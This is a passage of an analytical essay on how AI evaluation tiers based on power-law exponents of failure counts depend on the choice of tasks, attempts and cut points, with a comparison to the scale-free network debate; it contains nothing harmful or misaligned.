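The explanation lies in the hardest tasks. A task with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 0.004% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while a task with a 0.01% success rate has a 90% chance. The tasks that remain unsolved after k attempts are therefore mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, so the share left unsolved depends mainly on how many of these there are.

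Let f(p) be the density of success rates, which measures how thickly the tasks are packed around each value of p. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

unsolved share = ∫ (1−p)^k · f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and only values of p near zero contribute much. Suppose that the density there behaves like C · p^(b−1), where b and C are positive constants. Substituting u = kp gives

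unsolved share ≈ C · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−u) · u^(b−1) du = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

The remaining integral, Γ(b), depends only on b, so the unsolved share is a power law in k. Meir and colleagues derive the same formula. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

The failure count equals k when the system fails k times and then succeeds, which has probability p · (1−p)^k. The extra factor of p raises the power by one:

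P(failure count = k) ≈ C · Γ(b+1) · k^(−(b+1))

The exponent of the failure count is therefore α = b + 1. As the success rate approaches zero, the density of success rates levels off at a positive value at the cut point α = 2 and falls linearly to zero at the cut point α = 3. The table shows the results when the density is b · p^(b−1) for all p from 0 to 1.

| Density near zero | α | Solved on the first attempt | Unsolved after 100 attempts | Level |
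|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows like 1/√p | 1.5 | 33% | 8.8% | Limited |
| Constant | 2 | 50% | 0.99% | Limited |
| Shrinks like √p | 2.5 | 60% | 0.13% | Capable |
| Shrinks like p | 3 | 67% | 0.019% | Capable |
| Shrinks like p² | 4 | 75% | 0.0006% | Autonomous |

Very hard tasks can also be too rare for a power law to hold. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to cases where the density of per-attempt success rates p shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c/p), or a similar expression, near zero. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts then falls faster than any power of k, so every moment of the failure count is finite.

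### When success rates are spread evenly

The second row of the table is simple enough to work out exactly. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and

P(failure count = k) = ∫ p · (1−p)^k dp = 1/((k+1)(k+2))

The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. For large k, the probability of k failures approaches k^(−2), so α is exactly 2. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k+1), so the system solves about 91% of its tasks within 10 attempts, 99% within 100 and 99.9% within 1,000. But its mean failure count is infinite, and it belongs to the Limited Level.

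The mean is infinite because a system with success rate p on a task fails 1/p − 1 times on average before succeeding, and the average of 1/p over evenly spread success rates is infinite. The infinity comes entirely from tasks with success rates close to zero.

This example also reproduces the bend below 10 failures in the plots by Zhan and colleagues. The slope of 1/((k+1)(k+2)) on logarithmic axes is about 1.2 at 2 failures, 1.74 at 10 and 1.97 at 100. A line fitted between 10 and 100 gives an exponent of 1.90, a little below the true value of 2.

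### A few tasks can decide the tier

An evaluator can change a system's tier just by removing the hardest tasks, because the tail depends on them. In the earlier example with evenly spread success rates, removing every task with a success rate below 1% drops only one task in a hundred and raises first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 50.5%. But the mean failure count falls from infinity to 3.7 and the variance from infinity to about 170, so the system now meets the definition of the Autonomous Level.

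Adding hard tasks, by contrast, lowers the exponent and can move a system from the highest level to the lowest. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks whose success rates follow the last row of the table, and the evaluator adds 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 2%. First-attempt accuracy falls only from 75% to 73.5%, but the exponent of the tail falls from 4 to 2, and the exponent fitted between 10 and 100 failures falls from about 3.7 to about 1.

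A single task that the system never solves makes the mean infinite, even if the system solves a million others on the first attempt. This can happen with an easy task if the benchmark's answer key is wrong, because even a perfect system would fail it every time. The unsolved task wouldn't affect the fitted exponent, since a task without a success has no failure count to include in the fit. If an evaluator stopped at a maximum number of attempts and recorded that number, the task would appear as one isolated point at the end of the plot.

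Real data show how much one task can affect the exponent. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) analyzed 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models, from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The last column below gives a rough exponent for the failure count, based only on the drop in the unsolved share between 16 and 1,000 attempts.

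| Problems | Model | Never solved | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000 | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 from GSM8K (school word problems) | Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.32 |
| 128 from MATH | Llama 3 70B | 2 | 19.3% | 3.1% | 1.44 |
| 128 from MATH | Llama 3 8B | 2 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 1.39 |
| 140 from CodeContests (programming contests) | Llama 3 70B | 87 | 84.2% | 71.3% | 1.04 |

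The larger model leaves far fewer problems unsolved on GSM8K than on MATH, but its exponent is lower on GSM8K because of one problem, which it solved only 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 problems more than 20% of the time, so after a few dozen attempts the hard problem accounts for practically all the remaining failure. Without that problem, the failure counts would have an exponential tail and the model would reach the Autonomous Level.

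On MATH, the definition of the levels depends on two problems. If a problem has no successes in 10,000 attempts, its success rate could be 0.03%, which would mean an average of about 3,300 failures before the first success, or it could be zero, which would make that average infinite.

The exponent therefore describes a system together with a set of tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers partly create the power laws by aiming for a spread of difficulty, with few problems that are much too easy or much too hard. They also suspect selection bias, since a neat power law attracts more attention than a messy curve. If they are right, differences between exponents from two benchmarks partly reflect how the designers chose the questions.

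### Estimating the exponent from success rates

For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues report that b rises with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). Adding 1 gives exponents of 1.19 to 1.37, all at the Limited Level.

This conversion requires some extrapolation. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their curve to minus the logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the unsolved share only once a model has solved most of the problems. According to the fitted curve, the largest model solves about 87% of the problems within 10,000 attempts, but the smallest solves only about 26%. For the small models, the tail exponent is therefore an extrapolation to more attempts than anyone has made.

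Schaeffer and colleagues also use the link between success rates and the tail to estimate b in a new way. They fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, rather than a line to the unsolved share, and calculate b from the distribution's shape near zero. Most problems with success rates below 1/n, where n is the number of attempts per problem, show no successes, so their rates are hard to measure individually. The method instead requires the fitted distribution to put the right share of problems in that range.

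With all the data, the new estimates agreed closely with the fitted lines for the Pythia models. On artificial data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller than that of a fitted line, which means it needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. Such a claim can be checked only on artificial data, but those data are guaranteed to follow a power law.

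In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this estimator puts too much weight on very hard tasks because it sorts success rates into bins of unequal width. When they gave it evenly spread success rates, the fitted distribution had a visible excess near zero. This error would push the exponent down.

They instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes on each task. They also spend more attempts on the hardest tasks, since knowing whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75% adds almost no information about the tail. Their method predicted pass@k at least as well as the older methods across the models and budgets they tested.

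Kazdan and colleagues also explain how a small number of attempts can mislead. Suppose that the unsolved share after k attempts is

0.9/k^1.5 + 0.01/k^0.5

Up to about 90 attempts, the first term is larger and the curve looks like a power law with b near 1.5. Far beyond that, the second term dominates and b is 0.5. An evaluator who fits failure counts from 10 to 100 would get an exponent of about 2.4 and choose the Capable Level, but the tail's exponent is 1.5, so the mean is infinite.

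### More tasks can't replace more attempts

Singh and Singh prove that a larger benchmark doesn't solve this problem if the system makes a fixed number of attempts, n, at each task. The number of successes per task then determines only the first n moments of the distribution of the success rate p (the means of p, p² and so on up to p^n). Adding tasks makes the estimates of these moments more precise but gives no information about the others.

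Their proof includes an example that falls exactly on the Survival Game's cut points. The first set of tasks has the density 2p, which gives α = 3. The second adds a tiny wave to this density, chosen so that the first n moments don't change. The wave makes the density slightly positive at p = 0, which gives α = 2. An evaluator who makes n attempts per task would get identical statistics from both sets, no matter how many tasks she used, even though the first belongs to the Capable Level and the second to the Limited Level.

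How much this matters depends on the data. For Llama 3 70B on MATH, 16 attempts per problem are compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to 3.1–3.2%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real benchmark would leave more uncertainty.

One can fill the gap by assuming a beta distribution, but that assumption can be badly wrong. On GSM8K, the fitted beta distribution predicts that 0.001% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual figure is about 0.2%. A smooth curve can't represent a single problem that is much harder than all the others.

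The limit applies to any test that stops after a fixed number of attempts. The Survival Game avoids it by ranking every candidate answer, which gives each question a complete failure count but changes what counts as an attempt.

### What counts as an attempt

The derivation of α = b + 1 assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that it excludes systems that reflect on their mistakes or repair a program after seeing it fail. If such a system learns from its errors, its chance of success rises with each attempt and long runs of failure become rarer. If a system gets stuck on a bad idea, its chance of success falls and long runs of failure become more common.

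Failure counts alone can't separate these effects from the difficulty of the tasks. If a system's chance of success on a single task is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the probability of k failures before the first success is 1/((k+1)(k+2)), the same as for evenly spread success rates. An exponent of 2 can therefore come from a varied set of tasks or from a system that gets worse the longer it tries.

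In the Survival Game's language tests, an attempt is a word in the model's ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used data in which each attempt is a complete solution, written by a model and marked right or wrong, according to AIMS's dataset page, *Large Language Monkeys*.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose a model's highest-ranked word matches the author's 99% of the time, independently at each position. It has a failure count of zero at 99% of positions, but it would reproduce a whole 300-word solution only about 5% of the time. It might still solve the problem far more often by writing a different solution. However, a model that writes on its own has to recover from its mistakes, whereas the word test replaces each wrong word with the author's before the model predicts the next one.

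Human word choice also limits the exponent. Suppose a model assigns each possible next word the exact probability that a person would choose it. The model does best by guessing words from most to least probable, and its failure counts then have the same distribution as people's choices. If these choices follow a power law with an exponent of 1.6, even this perfect model has an exponent of 1.6 and belongs to the Limited Level. More parameters can't improve on this unless the model has memorized the text.

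Such a limit might be one reason the exponents of the larger Qwen2.5 models began to fall below the straight line that Zhan and colleagues used for their projections. Zhan and colleagues suggest limits in data and training, which would have the same effect, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ranking words would place the perfect model very far from a model that picks words uniformly at random, but if both models draw words at random instead, they need the same number of draws on average. When the perfect model draws words according to their probabilities, a word with probability q takes 1/q draws on average to appear. It is also the right word with probability q, so it contributes q · 1/q = 1 to the mean number of draws. With 100,000 possible words, the mean is 100,000 draws for both models.

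### The Scale-Invariance Assumption

To justify counting failures up to a reference answer, Zhan and colleagues introduce the Scale-Invariance Assumption, which has two parts:

1. The number of failures before the system finds any correct solution, X, follows a power law.
2. X is linearly related to the number of failures before it finds one particular solution, X*.

If X* is always, say, five times X, every count moves the same distance to the right on the logarithmic plot. The slope doesn't change, so the reference answer gives the correct exponent but the wrong counts.

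For the first part, Zhan and colleagues cite their near-straight plots and sandpile analogy. But the plots show X*, the number of failures before the reference word, so they are evidence about X only if the second part holds. Zhan and colleagues write that they "have not verified its correctness for now" and plan to do so later.

Taken literally, the second part fails whenever the first attempt is correct but differs from the reference, because X is then zero and X* is positive, so X* cannot be a multiple of X. Zhan and colleagues could reply that only the tail matters, where both counts are large. The assumption could hold there, but only if the number of correct alternatives that the system finds before the reference grew in exact proportion to its failures.

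If the relation is curved instead, the exponent changes. Suppose that X* grows like X^s. The probability that X* is at least x is then proportional to x^(−(α−1)/s), so the exponent measured with the reference answer is

α* = 1 + (α − 1)/s

With s = 2, a system with a true exponent of 3.5 gets a measured exponent of 2.25 and drops from the Autonomous Level to the Capable Level. This could happen if harder tasks also allow more correct answers, as when a long proof can be written in many ways but a sum has only one answer.

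If each attempt is a complete answer, X* can't be lower than X. This doesn't hold for the word-by-word test, because that test gives the model the correct beginning of the solution, and a model that could never start a proof might still predict its later words well.

An evaluator could test this assumption by taking problems with answers that a program can check, letting a system write complete solutions until one is correct, and comparing the exponent with the one from the word ranking. Mathematics and coding would be the natural places to start.

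### School arithmetic with the working written out

The Llama 3 results on GSM8K come close to such a test. Zhan and colleagues concluded from the low exponents on this benchmark that language models can hardly add or subtract, but their test did not give the models room to work out the answer. In the data that Singh and Singh analyzed, Llama 3 70B wrote complete solutions. It could solve 126 of the 127 problems in more than one of every five attempts, and it left fewer than 1% unsolved after 16 attempts.

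The comparison is imperfect because Zhan and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model of about the same size but don't say which version, while Singh and Singh's data come from the version trained to follow instructions. The 127 problems are also only a sample of GSM8K. Still, a model that solves nearly all of these problems can do more than barely add, since most of them require several calculations in a row.

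The number format may explain the low exponents. According to Zhan and colleagues, the answers usually have no more than two digits. A model that had no time to calculate the answer but knew it was below 100 would have about a hundred candidates to choose from. Its failure counts would be spread almost evenly up to 99, which gives an exponent near 0 in the window from 10 to 100. The test would then measure how well the model guesses without calculating.

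The exponent calculated above for written solutions, 1.32, is also at the Limited Level, so the two kinds of attempt happen to give the same label. But with written solutions, the label comes from one unusually hard problem and is not evidence of whether the model can do arithmetic.

### The 30-year projection and the mathematics of 2026

Zhan and colleagues projected in February 2025 that training a model large enough for the Autonomous Level in mathematics would become possible in about 30 years. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total edge weight. The problem had been open for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've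 been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They named the model as 6.2 Astra and described their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

This doesn't strictly refute the projection, which is about the size at which an exponent for predicting the words of human solutions reaches 3. Nobody has published that exponent for the models of 2026. The three researchers also checked the result, and that checking counts as supervision in Zhan and colleagues' sense.

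It does count against the practical meaning they give the levels. They say a system at the Limited Level cannot realistically find solutions on its own. If the 2026 models are still at that level, the description is wrong, because one of them found a solution that experts had sought for decades. If the models have already moved past it, progress was much faster than projected. Either way, anyone who took the 30 years as a forecast of when AI would do original mathematics would have been badly misled.

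A success like this doesn't show that the model's failure counts have a thin tail. A system with an exponent of 1.5, whose counts follow a power law that starts at 1, solves about 97% of its tasks with fewer than 1,000 failures. If its users can make 1,000 attempts at each task and can reliably recognize a correct proof, it will regularly produce impressive results while still at the Limited Level. Researchers don't write papers about the other 3% of tasks, which make up the tail.

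Published successes also leave out how many problems the researchers tried. One system might solve ten open problems out of ten, and another ten out of a thousand. Both would lead to ten papers, but the second system also has 990 problems with long or unfinished runs of failure. Estimating the tail would require a list of problems fixed in advance and a record of the number of attempts on each, including the unsolved ones.

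## How moving the cut points changes the conclusions

Evaluators can agree on the tasks, on what counts as an attempt and on every fitted exponent, and still put the same system in different tiers because they chose different cut points.

The cut points 2 and 3 are the exponents above which the mean and variance, respectively, of an infinite power-law tail become finite. An evaluator whose system ranks a finite list may prefer a boundary based on the average number of failures per task she can accept. If the list has about 100,000 candidates and the failure counts follow a power law that starts at 1, an average of 10 failures per task corresponds to an exponent of about 2.03, an average of 100 to about 1.65, and an average of 1,000 to about 1.35.

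Moving a cut point relabels only the systems whose exponents lie between the old value and the new one. In the results of Zhan and colleagues, the exponents for finding an image from a description go up to about 1.7, so lowering the cut from 2 to 1.65 would move the best of these systems from the Limited Level to the Capable Level. The recommendation systems have exponents below 1 and would stay at the Limited Level with any of the three budgets. The finding that almost all AI systems are at the Limited Level therefore holds for recommendation, but for image search it depends on the cut point. It is most sensitive to the cut point for coding, competition mathematics and searching Wikipedia titles, where the systems were already close to the Capable Level.

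Moving the cut points doesn't change the order of the systems on a given task. A system with an exponent of 1.7 ranks above one with 1.5 wherever the cut points are, but the two are in different tiers only if a cut point falls between those values.

### The model size needed to reach a level

Cut points have a much larger effect on projections. In the projection by Zhan and colleagues, the exponent grows with the number of parameters N as α = a · N^b, so it reaches a cut point α₁ at the size

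N₁ = (α₁/a)^(1/b)

For a second cut point α₂, the same formula gives N₂. Dividing one by the other cancels a:

N₂/N₁ = (α₂/α₁)^(1/b)

Moving the cut point from α₁ to α₂ multiplies the required size by (α₂/α₁)^(1/b). The exponents of language models grow slowly with size, so b is small and 1/b is large.

Assume, for illustration, that the exponent for general language is 1.6 at 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in the fit, and reaches 3 at 10^26 parameters, as Zhan and colleagues project. Then

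b = ln(3/1.6) / ln(10^26 / (7.2 × 10^10)) ≈ 0.018

and 1/b is about 55. The table shows the size needed for various cut points. The last column follows the paper's timeline, in which the largest trainable size doubles every 18 months.

| Cut point | Parameters needed | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite mean) | 1.7 × 10^16 | 21 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 48 |
| 2.9 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 66 |
| 3 (finite variance) | 10^26 | 70 |
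| 3.1 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 74 |
| 4 (finite mean of x³) | 8.5 × 10^32 | 104 |

Lowering the cut point from 3 to 2.9 divides the required size by about 6.6. Few people would notice the difference between systems with exponents of 2.9 and 3, but a model 6.6 times smaller is a very different engineering project. The date moves only four years earlier, because a factor of 6.6 is fewer than three doublings.

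These figures depend on the assumed starting exponent, but not enough to change the conclusions. If it is 1.5 instead of 1.6, a cut at 2.9 divides the size by 5.5, and a cut at 2 requires 1.4 × 10^17 parameters. If it is 1.7, the cut at 2.9 divides the size by 8.0, and the cut at 2 requires 1.5 × 10^15 parameters.

For structured tasks, the choice between the two standard cut points matters even more. In coding, the projection of 10^18 parameters and 30 years is for the Autonomous Level, but the models that Zhan and colleagues tested were already approaching the Capable Level. If that means an exponent of 1.8 at 72 billion parameters, the same trend line reaches the Capable Level's cut point of 2 at about two trillion parameters, less than two years after the paper appeared. The same measurements could therefore support a report of "decades away" or "almost here", depending on the cut point.

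In the formula, an error that multiplies every exponent by the same factor has the same effect on the projected size as dividing the cut point by that factor. For example, treating whole-number counts as continuous can raise an exponent from 2.9 to 3.1. If it raised every exponent in the same proportion, the projected size would be about 40 times too small.

If the exponents of larger models keep falling below the straight line, b is smaller and the required size is even more sensitive to the cut point. Halving b squares the factor by which the size changes, so lowering the cut from 3 to 2.9 would divide the size by 43 instead of 6.6.

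### When the labels change but the order holds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how exponents respond to a change of criterion in a different setting, the amount of training a model needs. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, they used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts, rules and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. They controlled the depth of the proof, roughly the number of consecutive steps the model has to make, and counted the training steps it needed to get 90% of new puzzles right.

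The number of training steps grew as a power of the depth. These exponents describe how quickly the required training grows, so a larger one is worse, and they are unrelated to infinite means or variances. But they show how changing the criterion can affect the conclusions. Wang and colleagues used five versions of the puzzles, each allowing more kinds of rule than the last. They repeated the fit with an accuracy target of 85%, and again with total computation in place of the number of training steps.

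| Rules allowed | Training steps, 90% target | Training steps, 85% target | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Also "and" | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.26 |
| Also "not" | 1.77 | 1.82 | 2.26 |
| Also "or" | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| Also "for all" | 2.60 | 2.73 | 3.12 |

Relaxing the target to 85% raised every exponent by 0.05 to 0.13 without changing their order. The exponents rose because the easier target reduced training by a larger proportion on shallow proofs than on deep ones. If someone sorted the five versions into tiers with cut points at 2 and 3, which Wang and colleagues don't do, none would change tier.

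Measuring total computation instead would change three of the five tiers. The exponents for the versions that add "and" and "not" cross the cut point at 2, and the exponent for the version that adds "for all" crosses the one at 3. The order stays almost the same. "And" and "not" are tied at 2.26, and they change places under two other measures, by less than the margin of error. The choice of measure therefore barely affects which rules make training most demanding, but it can change a version's tier.

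### When the order changes too

A stricter criterion can also reverse an order if one system starts ahead and another improves faster. The order of projected model sizes can reverse in the same way. Suppose that at 72 billion parameters, one task has an exponent of 1.8 and b = 0.02, and another has an exponent of 1.5 and b = 0.04. With a cut point at 2, the first task requires the smaller model (1.4 × 10^13 parameters, against 9.6 × 10^13). With a cut point at 3, it requires a model thousands of times larger than the second task does (8.9 × 10^21 parameters, against 2.4 × 10^18).

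Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) work out when changing the criterion has such effects in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. In their experiment, a model reads a list that assigns a task to each of K names, then some distracting text, and then a question about one of the names. Recall gets worse as K grows. They define K₅₀ as the list length at which recall falls halfway from the model's single-name score to chance. Across 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82.

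Would this exponent be the same if the criterion were 90% of the original performance instead of 50%? Ravulapalli and Chadha describe each model's performance with a curve that is equivalent to

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K₅₀)^β)

where r is the share of performance that remains, and β determines how sharply it falls. Setting r equal to a required share q and solving for K gives

K_q = K₅₀ · ((1−q)/q)^(1/β)

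If β is the same for every model, a stricter q multiplies all their results by the same number, so the models keep their order and the exponent stays at 0.82. If β varies, the fitted exponent still stays the same as long as 1/β is uncorrelated with the logarithm of model size. Otherwise the exponent changes, and the order of the models can change too.

For example, suppose one model has K₅₀ = 20 and β = 0.8, and another has K₅₀ = 12 and β = 1.6. The first is better at the 50% criterion, but at 90% it can handle a list of 1.3 names and the second a list of 3.0. Their ranking reverses at a criterion of about 69%.

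Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't observe such a reversal among their models. But β ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, and models with a higher K₅₀ tended to have a lower β, a combination that makes a reversal possible. A ranking by K₅₀ is therefore weak evidence about which model to trust with a task that requires nearly perfect recall.

In one published case, moving the cut-off between tiers changed both the labels and the order. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied which arguments eight language models emphasize when they answer questions on 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. For each model, they sorted the arguments into four tiers by how often the model makes them in answers limited to 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, with five answers at each length. An argument is "Core" if it appears in at least half of the answers at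 every length, "Contextual" if it does so only at some lengths, "Marginal" if it appears but in fewer than half of the answers at every length, and "Absent" if it never appears.

With five answers, "at least half" means at least three. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also tried cut-offs of two and four. Of the 1,924 model-argument pairs, 67% stayed in the same tier under all three cut-offs, and all but three of the others moved by only one tier.

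The 67% figure somewhat overstates how stable the tiers are, because it includes 582 combinations in which the argument never appears, and these are Absent under any cut-off. Among the other 1,342, only about 53% kept their tier. The tiers also depend partly on chance. When the researchers resampled the five answers and assigned the tiers again, the new tier matched the original 84% of the time, or about 77% without the Absent arguments.

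They then compared the models by the share of arguments that were Core. The order under the loosest cut-off was close to the original one, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Under the strictest cut-off, the correlation with the original order was only 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from first under the loosest cut-off to a tie for fifth under the strictest, while Gemma 4 31B rose from fifth to second.

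Moving a cut point can't reorder exponents, but it can reorder the models here because their ranks depend on a count of labels. A ranking of AI systems by the number of tasks on which they reach a given level could change in the same way. Suppose one system has an exponent of 2.1 on each of three tasks, and another has 1.5, 2.6 and 2.8. With a cut point at 2, the first system passes on all three tasks and the second on two. At 2.5, the first passes on none and the second still passes on two.

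### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists have argued for years about a classification that uses the same two cut points. A network consists of nodes, such as people or websites, and the connections between them. A node's degree is the number of connections it has. In 1999, Barabási and Albert reported that the degrees in three very different networks followed power laws, and suggested this pattern was universal. Researchers call networks with this pattern "scale-free".

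Network scientists never agreed on how strictly to define "scale-free". Some require the exponent to be between 2 and 3, the same range as the Capable Level of the Survival Game. This range matters in theory. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, mentions a celebrated result that an epidemic can always reach a large share of a scale-free network with an exponent below 3, however hard the disease is to catch. He adds that this holds only for infinite networks.

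In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tried to determine how common scale-free networks are. Clauset had led the earlier work on fitting power laws, and they applied its methods to 928 networks from biology, technology, social life and other fields. Many of these networks have more than one list of degrees. On a website where users follow each other, for example, one can count followers, accounts followed, or both. Broido and Clauset used several definitions of "scale-free" and counted the networks that met each one.

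| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival distribution fits better, for at least 50% of the degree lists | 46% |
| Weakest | The goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject a power law, for at least 50% of the lists | 29% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 for at least 50% of the lists | 10% |
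| Strongest | Strong for at least 90% of the lists, and Super-Weak for at least 95% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Readers can choose the definition they prefer and see what conclusions follow, which a single label wouldn't allow.

The two cut points account for much of the rarity of Strong networks. An earlier version of *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) covered 927 networks and classed 10.6% as Strong. Including networks that were better fitted by a power law with an exponential cutoff raised this to only 11.4%. Also dropping the requirement that the exponent be between 2 and 3 raised it to 23%, almost the same as the 24% in the Weak category. More than half of the networks that would otherwise have qualified as Strong were excluded by their exponent alone. In the final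 version, the exponents cluster around 2, so many networks are close to the lower cut point.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, reached the opposite conclusion with a looser definition. They argue that real networks grow through many noisy processes, so nobody should expect an exact power law. In their definition, a distribution is a power law if

P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−(α−1))

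where ℓ(x) is any function that changes very slowly when x is large, such as a constant or a logarithm. The distribution can have any shape at small values, as long as the tail eventually approaches the right slope.

They estimated the exponent with three methods that converge to the true value for any distribution of this kind, given enough independent data. They called a list of degrees a power law if all three methods gave an exponent below 5. If any method indicated that the tail wasn't a power law at all, they called the list "not power-law", and they called the rest "hardly power-law". They described the cut point at 5 as "completely arbitrary" and invited readers to choose another.

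Among 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes, 49% of the undirected ones counted as power laws. Directed networks have separate lists for incoming and outgoing connections. Both lists were power laws in 24% of directed networks, and at least one was a power law in 82%. Voitalov and colleagues concluded that scale-free networks can't be called rare.

The two teams could agree on a network's exponent and still classify it differently. A network with an exponent of 4 can be a power law under Voitalov and colleagues' definition but can't be Strong under Broido and Clauset's. The teams also used different collections of networks, so the difference between 49% and 10% doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

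### "At least 50%" and "more than 50%"

Members of the same group continued the argument in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues, 2020). They imagine a universe in which every network has two layers, one scale-free and the other not. Every network in this universe is scale-free if the rule requires at least 50% of its layers to be scale-free, but none is if the rule requires more than 50%. They conclude that it makes no sense to apply the label to a whole network, just as it makes no sense to call a bucket ripe because of the percentage of ripe apples in it.

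The example is invented, but the directed networks of Voitalov and colleagues are close to it. Each network has two lists, so one list is enough to meet "at least 50%", while "more than 50%" requires both. The result is 82% with the first wording and 24% with the second.

Broido and Clauset's results were less sensitive to such rules. In the earlier version of the paper, a directed network produced three lists (incoming, outgoing and total), so "at least 50%" and "more than 50%" both meant at least two of the three. For the final version, they also tried the most permissive rule, which requires only one qualifying list. This merged the Strong and Strongest categories and raised their share to 18%, well above 10% or 4%, but most networks still did not qualify.

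How rare scale-free networks appear also depends on which networks the researchers included. Fungal networks made up 28% of the collection, and all of them were Not Scale Free. Without them, the Strong share would be 13% instead of 10%, and the Super-Weak share would be 65% instead of 46%.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues had two further objections, one of which was that Broido and Clauset tested for exact power laws, which even the best-known model of scale-free networks doesn't produce. In that model, new nodes prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, and the share of nodes with degree k is 4/(k(k+1)(k+2)). This approaches a power law with an exponent of 3 but is never exactly a power law. Broido and Clauset can answer that their Super-Weak category requires only that no alternative distribution fits better than a power law, not that the power law is plausible, and fewer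 than half of the networks met even that condition. A lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of the networks. This answer is good for describing the data but less convincing as evidence about the far tail, because a lognormal can also fit a finite sample better when the true distribution approaches a power law slowly.

The other objection was about sample size. Van der Hoorn and colleagues simulated growing networks with a true exponent of 2.1 and applied the same fitting method and test. For networks with fewer than about 10,000 nodes, the estimates were often wrong and the test usually rejected the power law. About 70% of Broido and Clauset's networks were smaller than that. Broido and Clauset had checked their method on artificial networks and reported that it put the scale-free ones in suitable categories. They had also made several choices that favored the power law,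 such as comparing it with other distributions only on the part of the data where it fitted best. These checks show that the method can recognize scale-free networks, but they don't rule out errors for small networks of other kinds.

Holme traces much of the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free." Some researchers use it to describe what a network would become if it kept growing forever by the same process, so for them a failed test on today's data proves little. Others use it to describe the data they have. He suggests keeping both meanings under different names, "emergent" and "statistical" scale-free networks.

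### The same choices for AI systems

The Survival Game combines these two ideas. It estimates exponents from finite data, but its levels refer to an infinite tail. Defenders of emergent scale-free networks can explain what the limit means, because real networks grow. A language model that ranks a fixed vocabulary has no corresponding growth process. The limit makes more sense when a model keeps generating new answers, because each answer extends the record further into the tail.

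The looser definition of Voitalov and colleagues suits AI systems better than an exact power law. For example, evenly spread success rates produce failure counts that approach an exponent of 2 without following an exact power law, much like the degrees in the network model above. An evaluator who required an exact power law would have to reject this case, even though its tail exponent is well defined. However, no finite data set can confirm that a distribution meets the looser definition, as Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge. For any sample size, some distributions with a power-law tail produce data that look as if they had none, and some distributions without one produce data that look as if they had one.

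Cutoffs also matter when levels on single tasks are combined into a verdict on a whole system. If artificial general intelligence requires the Autonomous Level in every basic human task, a system with an exponent of 5 on 99 tasks and 2.95 on the last one doesn't qualify, while a system with 3.05 on all 100 does. If the rule required the level in only 90% of the tasks, both would qualify. Zhan and colleagues argue that intelligence depends on the task, which is a reason to report the levels task by task.

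The most useful check to copy comes from Broido and Clauset, who removed the condition on the exponent and counted again. The recount needed no new data and showed how much of their result came from the cut points. For the Survival Game, an evaluator could publish the fitted exponents for every system and task, and list the ones that change level when the lower cut moves from 2 to 1.65, or the upper one from 3 to 2.9.

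## Measures proposed in place of tiers

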